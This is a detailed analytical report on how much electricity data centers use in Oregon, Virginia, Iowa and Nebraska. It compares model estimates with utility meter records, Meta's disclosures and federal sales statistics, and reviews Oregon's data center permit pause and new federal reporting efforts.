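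But 1.3 TWh seems low for the 44 other data centers, which have 29 percent of the floor space. If all types used the same amount of electricity per square foot, hyperscale facilities would have used 9.9 TWh in 2025 and the others 4.1 TWh. On that assumption, the two studies' estimates of hyperscale use differ by 2.8 TWh (12.7 minus 9.9), or almost 5 percent of state sales. The true difference is probably smaller, because hyperscale buildings are likely to use more electricity per square foot than telephone exchanges and small rented sites.

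The load coefficient could explain part of the remaining gap. Guidi and colleagues calculated a coefficient of 0.54 for the Pacific Northwest, and using it instead of 0.58 would reduce the 12.7 TWh to 11.8 TWh.

Guidi and colleagues counted 56 hyperscale facilities in Oregon and S&P counted 67, partly because they define the term differently. Guidi and colleagues required tens of megawatts of capacity, while S&P sets no minimum size and classifies a facility by how its owner develops and operates it. S&P's list is also more recent, so it could include buildings that opened after April 2025, and Guidi and colleagues dropped facilities they could not match to a map. In February 2026, Omelchuck found about 61 hyperscale facilities among 123 Oregon data centers in an online directory.

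Counts of all Oregon data centers also vary. OPB (2026) reported roughly 125 in August, a month before ECOnorthwest published its count of 111. The difference has little effect on electricity totals if the extra sites are small telecommunications facilities. A difference of 11 hyperscale facilities matters much more, because at the Harvard-led study's Oregon average of about 0.20 TWh each, they would add 2.2 TWh, or almost 4 percent of the state's sales.

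### Why data centers went to eastern Oregon

All 67 operating hyperscale facilities in the ECOnorthwest study are in eastern Oregon, where few of the state's people live. Omelchuck lists Amazon's sites near the Columbia River in Morrow and Umatilla counties, in the cities of Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla. Apple and Meta built in Prineville, in Crook County, and Google built in The Dalles, in Wasco County. Western Oregon has 41 data centers of other types, mostly around Portland and its suburb Hillsboro.

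Google arrived early, opening its first data center in The Dalles in 2006, according to *Data Centers' Climate Impacts in the Northwest*, a Sightline news release reprinted by Whatcom Watch. The release credits low taxes and cheap power with drawing the industry to the region. Columbia Riverkeeper, an environmental group, describes a similar bargain in *Dirty Secrets* (2026), in which counties offered cheap hydropower, tax breaks and subsidies in return for assurances of jobs.

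Taxes matter to data centers because their equipment is expensive. Oregon has no sales tax, so companies pay none when they first buy servers or later replace them. Data centers can also get property tax incentives meant to spur job growth, according to OPB.

Even with tax breaks, data centers pay a large part of some counties' property taxes. Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that Morrow County collected about $23 million from them, or 32 percent of its property taxes. Washington County, which includes Hillsboro, collected almost as much from data centers, but that was only 1.2 percent of its total. Data centers also provide about 15 percent of the jobs in Morrow County, compared with 0.2 percent statewide.

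The region's cheap power comes largely from dams on the Columbia River and its tributaries. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sells much of this electricity to local utilities. Low-cost hydropower helps explain why the region attracted data centers, although they do not qualify for Bonneville's lowest rates because the agency treats them as large new loads.

The climate reduces the electricity needed for cooling. In cool places, operators can blow filtered outside air past the servers for much of the year. Omelchuck gives a PUE of 1.05 to 1.2 for buildings cooled this way and 1.3 to 1.8 for traditional designs.

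Oregon is also a landing point for undersea cables to Asia. Existing data centers attract new ones because companies want their computers close to data they already store. In *Oregon Data Centers*, an S&P analysis, Thompson and Lenoir (2026) attribute the state's rapid growth to its cable connections, affordable land and abundant power. They also report that suitable land and renewable power are running short in Hillsboro, where some projects have struggled to secure enough electricity.

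Those shortages matter because 23 of the 32 planned data centers are in western Oregon. If companies complete all 32, data center floor space will grow by 80 percent in the west and 12 percent in the east. Future growth in electricity sales may therefore come from different utilities than past growth did.

### Which utilities sold the extra power

Recorded electricity sales reflect the concentration of data centers in a few counties. *Data Centers and the Oregon Energy Strategy* (Bayer, 2026), a presentation to a state legislative committee, compares sales in 2014 and 2024 using the state utility commission's annual statistics. Residential sales rose by 6 percent, while sales to commercial and industrial customers, which include data centers, rose by 39 percent.

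| Type of utility | Change in commercial and industrial sales, 2014 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cooperatives | +337% |
| Public utility districts | +33% |
| Investor-owned utilities | +11% |
| Municipal utilities | −6% |

Commercial and industrial sales more than quadrupled at the cooperatives, which are owned by their customers and many of which serve rural areas. Hyperscale data centers operate in only a few Oregon counties, so the increase must have come mainly from the few cooperatives that serve those counties. Northern Wasco County PUD, one of the public utility districts, works with Google, which has its data centers in The Dalles.

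Percentage increases can mislead because the cooperatives started from a small base. Investor-owned utilities started with much larger sales, so an 11 percent increase could still represent a lot of electricity. At the May meeting, Bayer attributed much of the growth in commercial and industrial sales since about 2015 to data centers, especially in the territories of cooperatives and investor-owned utilities.

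These statistics also provide a rough check on ECOnorthwest's model. If commercial and industrial customers bought about two-thirds of the electricity sold in Oregon in 2024, or 40 TWh, a 39 percent increase means they bought about 11 TWh more than in 2014. At the average growth rate calculated above, data centers' modeled use would have risen by about 10 TWh over roughly the same period, slightly less than the recorded increase. If data centers had used much more electricity in 2024 than the model estimates, other businesses would have had to cut their purchases.

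The check cannot confirm the 23 percent figure because the sales category in the chart combines data centers' purchases with those of factories, farms, shops and offices. If other businesses' use grew by several terawatt-hours, data centers' use grew by less than the model's estimate.

### The permit pause and the lawsuit

As the industry grew, Oregon's politicians became less welcoming. In July 2026 Governor Kotek said the state needed to "stop being a cheap date" for data centers. On September 8 she ordered state agencies to pause requests to use or buy state property for data center projects until July 1, 2027 (Porter 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*).

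She went much further in a letter dated October 9, telling the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. She also told it to stop processing applications from cities and counties to renew or change wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. Most hyperscale data centers need such permits even on private land, so OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) described the order as an effective pause on most data center development in the state.

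Kotek wrote that the pause would give her time to consider the advisory committee's recommendations and allow for new policies in the 2027 legislative session. An Amazon executive said she had acted abruptly and Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in planned investment because of the order. Local officials in rural Oregon said the order had taken them by surprise, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

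The City of Umatilla declared an emergency on October 20. It estimated that the pause would cost it $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure improvements. On November 11 the city and Umatilla County asked a state circuit court to order the department to resume processing the permits. According to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026), their main legal argument is that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any of the department's rules, so those rules still apply and the department must judge each application on its merits.

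The pause could also drive away more than $1.2 billion in private investment under negotiation, according to the petition. The two governments estimated that figure themselves, and it covers deals that companies might have delayed or dropped anyway.

The pause is somewhat narrower in practice than the order suggests. A department spokesperson told OPB that staff keep working on draft permits until the public comment stage. The order also does not require existing data centers to reduce their electricity use. If companies add servers to buildings that already have permits, data centers' share of sales could keep rising during the pause.

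The city and county were still preparing for court on November 18, and the pause remained in effect. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, whose members include Umatilla County's commission chair, had stopped taking public comments on October 24 and was writing its final recommendations to the governor. The legislature convenes in January 2027.

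## Utility filings and companies' own meter readings

Electricity suppliers meter each customer's use to bill for it, so they don't have to assume how much of its capacity a data center draws, as the estimates for Oregon and for hyperscale facilities do. Adding up the metered use of a utility's data center customers gives the electricity they bought. The total depends on which customers the utility treats as data centers, and it omits power that a site generates for itself.

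Few utilities publish the total amount of electricity they sell to data centers. Data center companies often insist on confidentiality, and a utility with only one or two of them as customers could not publish a total without revealing how much a particular company uses.

Virginia has the best public records. Dominion Energy's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025) mentions 54 data center customers, enough that a total doesn't reveal how much electricity any one of them uses. Virginia's utilities also have to explain their forecasts to PJM, the regional grid operator, before PJM adds their expected data center growth to its own forecast. In a letter to PJM, Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center practice, writes that the company has collected detailed meter data on its data center customers since 2013. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC) told PJM that it has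 more than a decade of hourly readings for individual buildings. Both companies publish totals but not the readings themselves.

### Dominion's data center sales

Data centers bought 28 percent of the electricity that Dominion Energy's subsidiary Virginia Power sold in 2025, up from 26 percent in 2024. Both figures come from Dominion's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), which the company filed with the federal securities regulator.

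Figures for earlier years come from presentations to PJM. Dominion Energy (2023) put the share at 21 percent for 2022, and Dominion Energy's *2023 15-Year Data Center Plan* (2023) put it at 24 percent for January through August 2023. The company adjusted both figures for unusual weather. T&D World's *Data Centers to Keep Dominion Sales Growth Above Average* quotes chief executive Bob Blue as saying about 20 percent when he reported the 2022 results.

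| Year | Data centers' billed demand (MW) | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,767 | 21% |
| 2023 | 3,183 | 24% (January to August) |
| 2024 | 3,584 | 26% |
| 2025 | 4,149 (forecast) | 28% |

Data centers' billed demand, the peak power on which Dominion bases part of a customer's bill, grew by half between 2022 and 2025. Their share of sales grew by only a third because their purchases also raised total sales.

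Virginia Power's weather-adjusted sales grew by 5.4 percent in 2025, according to Utility Dive. Data centers' share of sales rose from 26 to 28 percent that year, so they accounted for about 65 percent of the growth. Because Dominion rounds its shares to whole numbers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 45 to 85 percent.

### From one utility to the whole state

Dominion's 28 percent is not Virginia's statewide share, because Virginia Power also serves part of North Carolina and other suppliers serve much of Virginia. The statewide share is the electricity that data centers in Virginia bought from all suppliers, divided by the state's total electricity sales.

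NOVEC is much smaller than Dominion but sells a far larger share of its electricity to data centers. It sold 12.2 TWh in 2024, and more than 65 percent of that, or at least 7.9 TWh, went to data centers, according to its annual report, *Powering Progress*. In a presentation to PJM, NOVEC (2025) put the share at 69 percent for the year to July 2025.

Dominion's filing gives the data center share as a percentage, but its billed demand can be converted to energy with a load factor (average draw divided by billed demand). *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell 2025) puts the industry's load factor at about 90 percent. Billed demand rose from 3,183 MW in 2023 to 3,584 MW in 2024, and the midpoint, about 3,380 MW, is a reasonable average for 2024. Multiplying that by 0.9 and by the 8,784 hours in a leap year gives 26.7 TWh.

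Other Virginia cooperatives also serve data centers. In 2023, Dominion Energy projected that those data centers would need 228 MW in 2024, or about 1.8 TWh at the same load factor.

| Supplier | Estimated data center use, 2024 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Dominion | 26.7 |
| NOVEC | 7.9 |
| Other cooperatives | 1.8 |
| Total | 36.4 |

EIA records 138.0 TWh of sales in Virginia in 2024, so data centers' statewide share was about 26 percent. Dominion's own share that year was also about 26 percent. NOVEC's very high share raises the state average, and suppliers with few data centers lower it.

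The Dominion figure is the largest source of uncertainty. NOVEC's data centers drew about 900 MW on average in 2024 and 1,050 MW at the July peak, a load factor of 86 percent. Using that load factor for Dominion would lower the statewide share to just under 26 percent. Applying a 90 percent load factor to Dominion's full 2024 demand of 3,584 MW would raise the share to 27.5 percent.

Dominion's percentages suggest the true figure is toward the low end. If 26.7 TWh was 26 percent of Virginia Power's sales, the company sold about 103 TWh. Subtracting that and NOVEC's sales from the state total leaves 23 TWh for every other supplier in Virginia, plus any of the 103 TWh that Virginia Power sold outside the state. EIA attributes 6.0 TWh of Virginia's sales to energy-only suppliers alone, so 23 TWh seems low. If Virginia Power sold 95 TWh instead, its data centers used 26 percent of that, or 24.7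 TWh, and the statewide share was about 25 percent.

The estimate for the other cooperatives is the least reliable, because Dominion was projecting the use of other companies' customers. Such projections can be far off. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative (ODEC) supplies power to 11 local cooperatives in Virginia, Maryland and Delaware. Newbill (2025), in *ODEC Large Load Adjustments*, compared forecast and metered monthly peaks at one data center complex. The metered peaks averaged 124 percent of the forecast in 2022, but 76 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in the first seven months of 2025. Even so, leaving out the other cooperatives would lower the statewide share by only 1.3 percentage points.

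### Why the hyperscale estimate for Virginia is lower

The article that Fortune reprinted compares Dominion's 28 percent with the 15.5 percent that Grist calculated for hyperscale facilities in Virginia.

The difference in dates explains about 2 points of the gap, since Dominion's share for 2024 was 26 percent. The difference between Dominion's territory and the whole state explains almost none of it, because the statewide share was also about 26 percent. That leaves roughly 11 points, or 15 TWh, between the 36.4 TWh estimated from utility records and the 21.4 TWh behind Grist's figure. The hyperscale study's year ended in April 2025 rather than December 2024, so the gap would be slightly larger if both estimates covered the same months.

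Most of the 15 TWh must come from data centers outside the study, either smaller colocation and private sites or hyperscale facilities that it missed. The study includes 142 facilities in the whole state, but Dominion alone expected to have connected 160 data centers between 2013 and the end of 2023, and NOVEC served 59 buildings at the end of 2024.

Seven customers accounted for 72 percent of Dominion Energy's data center demand in 2025, according to the company. It describes cloud companies as its largest group of data center customers and colocation companies as the second largest. If the top seven were all hyperscale, none of the others were, and the rest of the state had the same mix, then other data centers, such as colocation and private sites, would have used about 10 TWh in 2024 and could explain that much of the gap. Missing hyperscale facilities would account for the remaining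 gap of about 5 TWh.

National figures suggest the opposite, that hyperscale facilities account for most of the use the study missed in Virginia. By the International Energy Agency's estimate, the study missed about 38 TWh of hyperscale use nationally, or 46 percent of what it found. If it missed the same proportion in Virginia, the hyperscale facilities it missed there used about 10 TWh, and the other data centers it missed used about 5 TWh.

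Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, because a small customer can be a new hyperscale company, and a large colocation company can rent space to hundreds of small tenants. Missing facilities and other types of data center probably each explain between a third and two-thirds of the gap. Both calculations also assume that the study correctly estimated the electricity use of the 142 facilities it included, which the utilities' records give some reason to doubt.

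### A load coefficient from metered use

Based on NOVEC's published figures, its data centers together drew an average of about 900 MW in 2024. That was 36 percent of their roughly 2,500 MW of contracted capacity, which is the capacity of the electric service to their buildings. Capacity grew during the year, so the July figure of 2,347 MW is a fairer basis, and it gives 38 percent. This assumes that data centers took 65 percent of NOVEC's sales; if they took 69 percent, the result is 41 percent. The metered ratio of average draw to contracted capacity is therefore around 0.4, well below the coefficient of 0.58 that Guidi and colleagues used for hyperscale facilities.

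Dominion's records point to a similar value. Its data center customers had service agreements for 8,115 MW in 2024 and a billed demand of 3,584 MW, 44 percent of that amount. With a load factor of 90 percent, their average draw was about 40 percent of contracted capacity.

An older chart from Dominion Energy is not good evidence for a higher coefficient. It shows metered demand of 2,767 MW in 2022 and capacity of 4,580 MW, which would give about 0.54. The ratio is too high because the capacity figure covers only data centers connected since 2013, while the metered demand includes older ones.

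New buildings are one reason that metered use is so far below capacity. According to NOVEC, a data center draws little or no power when it first connects and then increases its use over several years. NOVEC's contracted capacity grew by 29 percent in the year to July 2025. That month, its data centers drew 1,387 MW at the system's peak, or 46 percent of their 3,034 MW of contracted capacity. If the capacity added in the previous year had drawn nothing, the rest would have run at 59 percent of capacity at the peak and about 51 percent on average. Even with this generous allowance for new buildings, the coefficient is below 0.58.

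Transmission limits also kept several of NOVEC's large customers in eastern Loudoun County from using their full contracted capacity. NOVEC expected those limits to end in early 2026.

Customers may also contract for more capacity than their buildings' equipment can use. If so, the utilities' coefficients are lower than those of Guidi and colleagues partly because the utilities divide by a larger capacity. The Virginia facilities in the hyperscale study have an average capacity of about 30 MW, close to the 33.5 MW average for Dominion's connections from 2013 to 2023. This similarity suggests that the capacity figures measure the same thing, but only weakly, because the two groups contain different buildings.

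The study's Virginia facilities have a combined capacity of about 4.2 GW, or 40 percent of the 10.5 GW that Dominion's and NOVEC's data centers had under contract in 2024. But their estimated electricity use is 59 percent of the statewide total calculated above. The study therefore overestimates each building's electricity use, unless these facilities used a much larger share of their capacity than the average Virginia data center or contracted capacity greatly exceeds what buildings can draw. Its Virginia total would still be too low for the whole industry because it includes too few buildings.

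The difference matters for Grist's finding that hyperscale facilities accounted for at least 10 percent of electricity sales in four states. A coefficient of 0.40 would give shares of 12.8 percent for Oregon, 10.7 for Virginia, 9.0 for Iowa and 6.9 for Nebraska, so only Oregon and Virginia would stay above 10 percent. Applying Virginia's coefficient to the other states would go too far, because many of Virginia's buildings were new and some could not get all the power they had contracted for. Even so, Iowa's share is less certain to exceed 10 percent than the range of modeled coefficients suggests.

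Contracts are an even worse guide to future use. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative's *2025 Large Load Adjustment* (2025) lists 33 data center sites and 12.8 GW of engineering agreements in Dominion's transmission zone, up from 17 sites and 3.6 GW a year earlier. Many of these agreements come before any decision to build. Dominion had contracts for 47 GW in July 2025, of which 30 GW covered only engineering studies, but Blackwell forecasts only 16.6 GW of demand in 2046.

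### Meta's campuses in four states

Some technology companies publish their own electricity use. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives annual figures for each data center campus the company owns. Meta's data centers worldwide used 6.97 TWh in 2020 and 18.06 TWh in 2024. More than 99 percent of the company's electricity came from the grid, so these figures should be close to what utilities sold to it. The accounting firm Ernst & Young reviewed some of the index's environmental data, though less thoroughly than in a full audit.

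The table shows Meta's campuses in the four states with the highest hyperscale shares.

| Campus | 2020 (TWh) | 2024 (TWh) | Change | Share of state sales, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prineville, Oregon | 0.69 | 1.73 | +152% | 2.9% |
| Altoona, Iowa | 0.98 | 1.59 | +62% | 2.9% |
| Sarpy, Nebraska | 0.52 | 1.26 | +142% | 3.6% |
| Henrico, Virginia | 0.20 | 0.95 | +365% | 0.7% |

Pyle and Simmons, in *Have Data Centers Driven Up Electricity Prices?*, cite Meta's index for the claim that its major campuses in Oregon, Iowa and Nebraska all more than doubled their electricity use. That is true of Prineville, Oregon, and Sarpy, Nebraska, but not of Altoona, Iowa.

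Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, used 34 percent less electricity in 2024 than in 2023. An estimate that multiplies capacity by a fixed coefficient would miss this drop, because the buildings and their electrical equipment were still there.

Meta's 15 American campuses used 12.8 TWh in 2024, about 16 percent of the 82 TWh that Guidi and colleagues estimated for all 403 hyperscale facilities. Meta's index does not list the campuses' power capacity, so readers cannot calculate a load coefficient for each site from the index alone.

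The index also covers states that Grist's article did not name. Meta's campus in Los Lunas, New Mexico, used 1.14 TWh in 2024, so other hyperscale facilities would have to use about 1.7 TWh for the state to reach 10 percent. In Utah, where Meta's Eagle Mountain campus used 1.12 TWh, other hyperscale facilities would have to use about 2.2 TWh for the state to reach 10 percent.

Company reports contain much less detail about leased data centers. Meta's electricity use in leased data centers almost quadrupled, from 0.80 TWh in 2020 to 3.07 TWh in 2024, but the index does not give their locations. Microsoft relies even more on leasing. Data centers it owns accounted for only about 43 percent of the 37.0 TWh the company used in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Microsoft breaks down its electricity use by location for the data centers it owns. Even a complete set of such reports from the big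 technology companies would therefore leave large gaps in states such as Virginia, where colocation companies do a lot of business.

### Metered evidence for Iowa and Nebraska

Meter readings show that Meta's Altoona campus alone uses 2.9 percent of the electricity sold in Iowa, which sets a minimum for the state's data center share. For the estimate of about 7.1 TWh for all hyperscale data centers in Iowa to be right, those other than Altoona would have to use about 5.5 TWh. If they used less than about 3.9 TWh, the hyperscale share of state sales would be under 10 percent.

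The evidence for Nebraska is somewhat better because it includes data from a utility as well as a company. Meta's Sarpy campus used 1.26 TWh in 2024, more than a third of the estimated 3.5 TWh used by all of the state's hyperscale facilities. Data centers accounted for 21 percent of the Omaha Public Power District's sales, which would equal 3.5 TWh if the district sold about 16.8 TWh that year, almost half of all the electricity sold in Nebraska. If it sold less, data centers served by other Nebraska utilities would have to make up the difference for the state to reach Grist's 10 percent threshold.

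## Federal sales statistics and the missing data center category

Meter readings from utilities and technology companies cover only some places and buildings. EIA's sales survey covers every state, and Grist uses it for the denominator of its shares. But the survey has no category for data centers, so it can't provide the numerator, the amount of electricity sold to them.

### How EIA counts electricity sales

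EIA's figures come from Form EIA-861, the Annual Electric Power Industry Report. About 1,735 larger power companies complete it, according to EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026). About 1,700 small companies complete a shorter version in most years and the full form once every eight years, which helps EIA estimate the details the short form omits. Under EIA's instructions, companies must report each year's sales by the following April 30 and can face a civil penalty of up to $13,273 a day if they don't.

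Companies that sell electricity report their sales in each state to the federal government by four classes of customer: residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. Data centers usually count as commercial, along with offices, shops, schools and hospitals. A company that sold 10 TWh to commercial customers would report the same figure whether data centers bought 1 TWh of it or 9 TWh.

The commercial total is not a reliable upper limit on electricity sales to data centers. Some utilities classify business customers by their line of work, while others use size or the rate a customer pays, so a large data center can be counted as industrial. A utility can also reclassify a customer, which shifts sales from one class to the other even though nobody's use has changed.

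EIA renewed the form in 2026 without adding a data center class, and federal approval for the current version runs until July 31, 2029. Because demand was rising, the agency did expand a related form with five questions about the spare generating capacity that grid operators keep running. Walton (2026), in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*, reports that in September EIA named data centers and manufacturing as the reasons national electricity use would grow by 2 percent in both 2026 and 2027.

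EIA can publish nearly all the answers on the form under each company's name, so the form does provide detail about individual suppliers. If a rural cooperative's sales to businesses suddenly triple, a new data center is a likely cause. Wilson and Reilly (2025) looked for such suppliers nationwide in *Identifying High-Demand Utilities in Virginia*. They scored each utility on the commercial share of its sales, its sales per customer and its sales per commercial customer, and labeled the top tenth "high-demand."

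Their statistical models identified high-demand utilities very accurately, but the models used the same measures that defined "high-demand." Any large commercial customer can raise a utility's score, so a high score does not prove that the utility serves data centers.

### Virginia's extra 30 terawatt-hours

Growth in commercial sales is better evidence of data center demand when it is too large to come from ordinary businesses. Virginia's commercial sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, according to *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers*, an EIA article reprinted by Certrec. EIA attributes the growth largely to data centers and also mentions electric vehicles and the replacement of oil and gas equipment in buildings with electric heating and appliances.

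These other causes are not specific to Virginia, so they should have raised commercial sales elsewhere too. But commercial sales grew much faster in Virginia than in any other state except Texas. California has far more electric cars than Virginia, and Florida's population grew quickly over the same years, but neither state's commercial sales grew nearly as much as Virginia's. Florida is not among the ten states with the highest hyperscale emissions in the Harvard-led study.

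A rough calculation can indicate how much the other causes could matter. Virginia customers other than data centers bought about 102 TWh in 2024, according to the estimate from utility records. Because that total includes homes and factories, the calculation assumes that other commercial customers bought about half as much, 50 TWh, in 2019. If their purchases had grown by 10 percent by 2025, they would account for 5 TWh of the increase and data centers for the other 25 TWh.

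Ten percent is probably too high. In Oregon, customers other than data centers increased their purchases by at most about 1 percent between 2020 and 2025. If the same were true in Virginia, data centers would account for nearly all of the state's increase. Electric vehicles are unlikely to change the result much. A million electric cars, each using 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year, would use 4 TWh, and most of that would count as residential because drivers mostly charge at home.

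An increase of 25 to 30 TWh equals 18 to 22 percent of the electricity sold in Virginia in 2024. The full data center share must be higher, since Virginia already had many data centers in 2019. This fits the estimate of about 26 percent from utility records. The sales figures do not separate growth at hyperscale facilities from growth at smaller colocation sites.

Peak demand is another check on the 30 TWh figure. Data centers draw fairly steady power, and that amount spread evenly over a year is about 3,400 MW. Certrec puts the 2025 summer peak in Dominion's transmission zone, which covers most of Virginia, at 23,905 MW, 23 percent higher than in 2019. That increase of about 4,500 MW is large enough to include a steady new load of 3,400 MW.

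The winter peak rose by about 7,900 MW, or 45 percent, to 25,413 MW. Data centers would add roughly the same amount in both seasons, so something else must also have raised the winter peak, such as electric heating or colder weather. Building electrification may therefore matter for Virginia's grid on cold days even if it explains little of the growth in annual commercial sales. Much of the heating would be in homes, which count toward residential sales.

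### Why the method works less well in Texas and Oregon

Texas is the only other state where commercial sales grew on a scale similar to Virginia's, but attributing that growth to data centers is much harder. Even if all the Texas facilities in the Harvard-led study had opened after 2019, their 4.6 TWh a year would account for only a small part of the increase.

Other data centers and cryptocurrency mines could explain more of the increase in Texas's commercial electricity sales. Ordinary businesses could too, since Texas has far more people than Virginia and a fast-growing economy. The same increase is much less unusual in Texas than in Virginia, so it is weaker evidence about data centers.

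The sales figures Bayer presented for Oregon combine the commercial and industrial classes. This avoids errors from utilities that classify data centers differently, but the drop in sales from a factory closure can then hide the increase from a new data center.

Both cases show that sales data work best as a check on other estimates. They cannot replace a count, but they can reveal that a data center estimate is far too low or too high for the recorded growth in sales.

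### EIA's pilot surveys

EIA has tried before to collect data directly from data centers. As part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, it studied 50 data center buildings to see whether it could publish separate statistics on data centers. In *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021), EIA concluded that it would need a high-quality list of facilities and the industry's cooperation. Guidi and colleagues later had trouble getting such a list.

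In 2024 the EIA used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency mines. The survey stopped after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters reporter Kearney. The agency's current administrator, Tristan Abbey, chose to start the data center surveys in a few states and expand from there.

On March 25, 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centers in these places and planned to ask each about at least one facility. The topics included energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

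Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Abbey the same day. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), urged EIA to require annual reports from data centers and other large loads and to publish the information. They argued that EIA already had the power to do this because a 1974 law lets it demand information from businesses engaged in "major energy consumption."

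They asked for annual electricity use and much more, including hourly and peak use, the prices companies pay, the split between AI and ordinary cloud computing, and the cost of grid upgrades and who pays for them. Most of these items matter for electricity bills and grid planning, but calculating a state's data center share requires only annual totals.

Abbey replied on April 9 that EIA would run a second round of pilots in at least three more states, finish both rounds by September 30 and then develop a mandatory survey (EIA, 2026). The pilots were meant to show which questions would produce good data, and Abbey wrote that the results would not be official statistics. Each company received only some of the questions, depending on where its data center was.

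The senators welcomed the plan for a mandatory survey but criticized the pilots. In an April 15 statement, Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that the pilots were voluntary, covered only a fraction of the country's data centers and required each company to report on as few as one facility. Nobody could calculate a state total from these responses, because the companies that respond and the facilities they choose may not be typical.

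### The proposed national survey

On November 27, EIA proposed Form EIA-872, an annual national survey of data centers whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects 1,400 respondents and plans to collect 2026 data in 2027. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form still needs approval from the White House budget office.

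The number of respondents is much lower than the industry database's count of more than 4,000 data centers, partly because many small ones would fall below the 1 MW threshold. If EIA can find the larger facilities, the survey should cover most of the industry's electricity use.

EIA counts any building, or separate part of a building, that mainly houses computing equipment, along with its power and cooling systems. It also counts campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on an account by the legal news service JD Supra. Including cooling should prevent a possible error in the Harvard-led study, whose capacity figures might cover only the computers at some sites.

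EIA does not state in the notice whether companies would have to respond, although Abbey had told the senators that the agency planned a mandatory survey. EIA also promises national statistics but does not mention state totals, Voltgrid News reports. The pilot results had not come out by late November, so outsiders could not yet judge how many companies had responded or which questions had caused trouble.

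### A new law changes Form EIA-861

In its analysis, Grist described the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as a bill before the Senate that would direct EIA to measure data centers' electricity use. The bill has since become law.

The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on November 19 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Hawley was one of two Republicans who voted against it. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*), and the President signed it on December 3 (White House, 2026, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*).

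The act is mainly about faster permits for energy projects. But according to Edwards's description of a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the act's sponsors, utilities will also have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. 商傳媒 reports that EIA must revise Form EIA-861 to include computing loads.

Adding a data center category to federal sales statistics could give a more direct measure of each state's data center share than the new survey. Utilities already have the meter readings and report their total sales. Dividing data center sales by total sales would give each state's share without assumptions about power capacity or average load.

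The shares will depend on how a computing load is defined. If the definition includes cryptocurrency mines, which Guidi and colleagues excluded, the shares will be higher than for ordinary data centers alone, especially in states with many mines. Utilities will also need a rule for mixed sites, such as an office building with a large server room. Without a common rule, the new category could have the same inconsistencies as the commercial and industrial classes.

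Figures for the new category will take time because EIA has to revise the form and companies report each year's sales the following spring. EIA released final 2025 figures in October 2026, so if the category first applied to 2027 sales, final state totals would probably appear in fall 2028.

### Other proposals and registries

In late October, Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act. The bill would require EIA to collect and publish information about individual data centers, including their owners and their energy and water use, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026). Companies that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million a day, about 75 times the maximum for Form EIA-861. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass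 it first.

Texas is collecting its own data through ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, which is surveying more than 400 data centers for an audit by Governor Greg Abbott (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT released its questions on September 18 (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). The size of the survey shows that much of the Texas industry lies outside the 22 hyperscale facilities in the Harvard-led study.

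Grid operators are also building lists of large customers. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported in July that PJM wanted a registry of large users in 13 states, whose power it could cut during shortages. 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have since approved a proposal that requires utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry.

Such a registry could help EIA find facilities, but it would give a poor estimate of data centers' share of a state's electricity sales. The average facility in the Harvard-led study has a capacity of about 40 MW, so many hyperscale buildings would fall below the 50 MW threshold unless the registry counted a whole campus as one customer.

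### Why companies keep their use confidential

Data center companies generally regard their electricity use as proprietary, according to Energy Central's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*. A competitor that knew a site's electricity use over time could estimate how much equipment the site holds, how busy that equipment is and how fast the company is expanding. If the competitor also knew the site's electricity rate, it could estimate a large part of the site's running costs and try to negotiate the same terms.

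When Wilson and Reilly asked city planners in Northern Virginia about individual data centers, the planners said the data would have to come from the power suppliers and the data centers themselves. The necessary nondisclosure agreements would have made the data difficult or impossible to obtain and might have limited what Wilson and Reilly could publish.

These reasons apply much more strongly to hourly readings and contract prices, which could help a competitor, than to an annual total published many months later. Meta already publishes the annual electricity use of each campus it owns. EIA also has a compromise for power marketers, which sell electricity without owning the local wires. It keeps some of their answers on Form EIA-861 confidential for nine months and can then publish them.

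The time needed to respond is a weaker objection. EIA estimates that Form EIA-872 takes about 8.7 hours per response (12,200 hours a year in total), less than the average of 13.4 hours that power companies spend on Form EIA-861.

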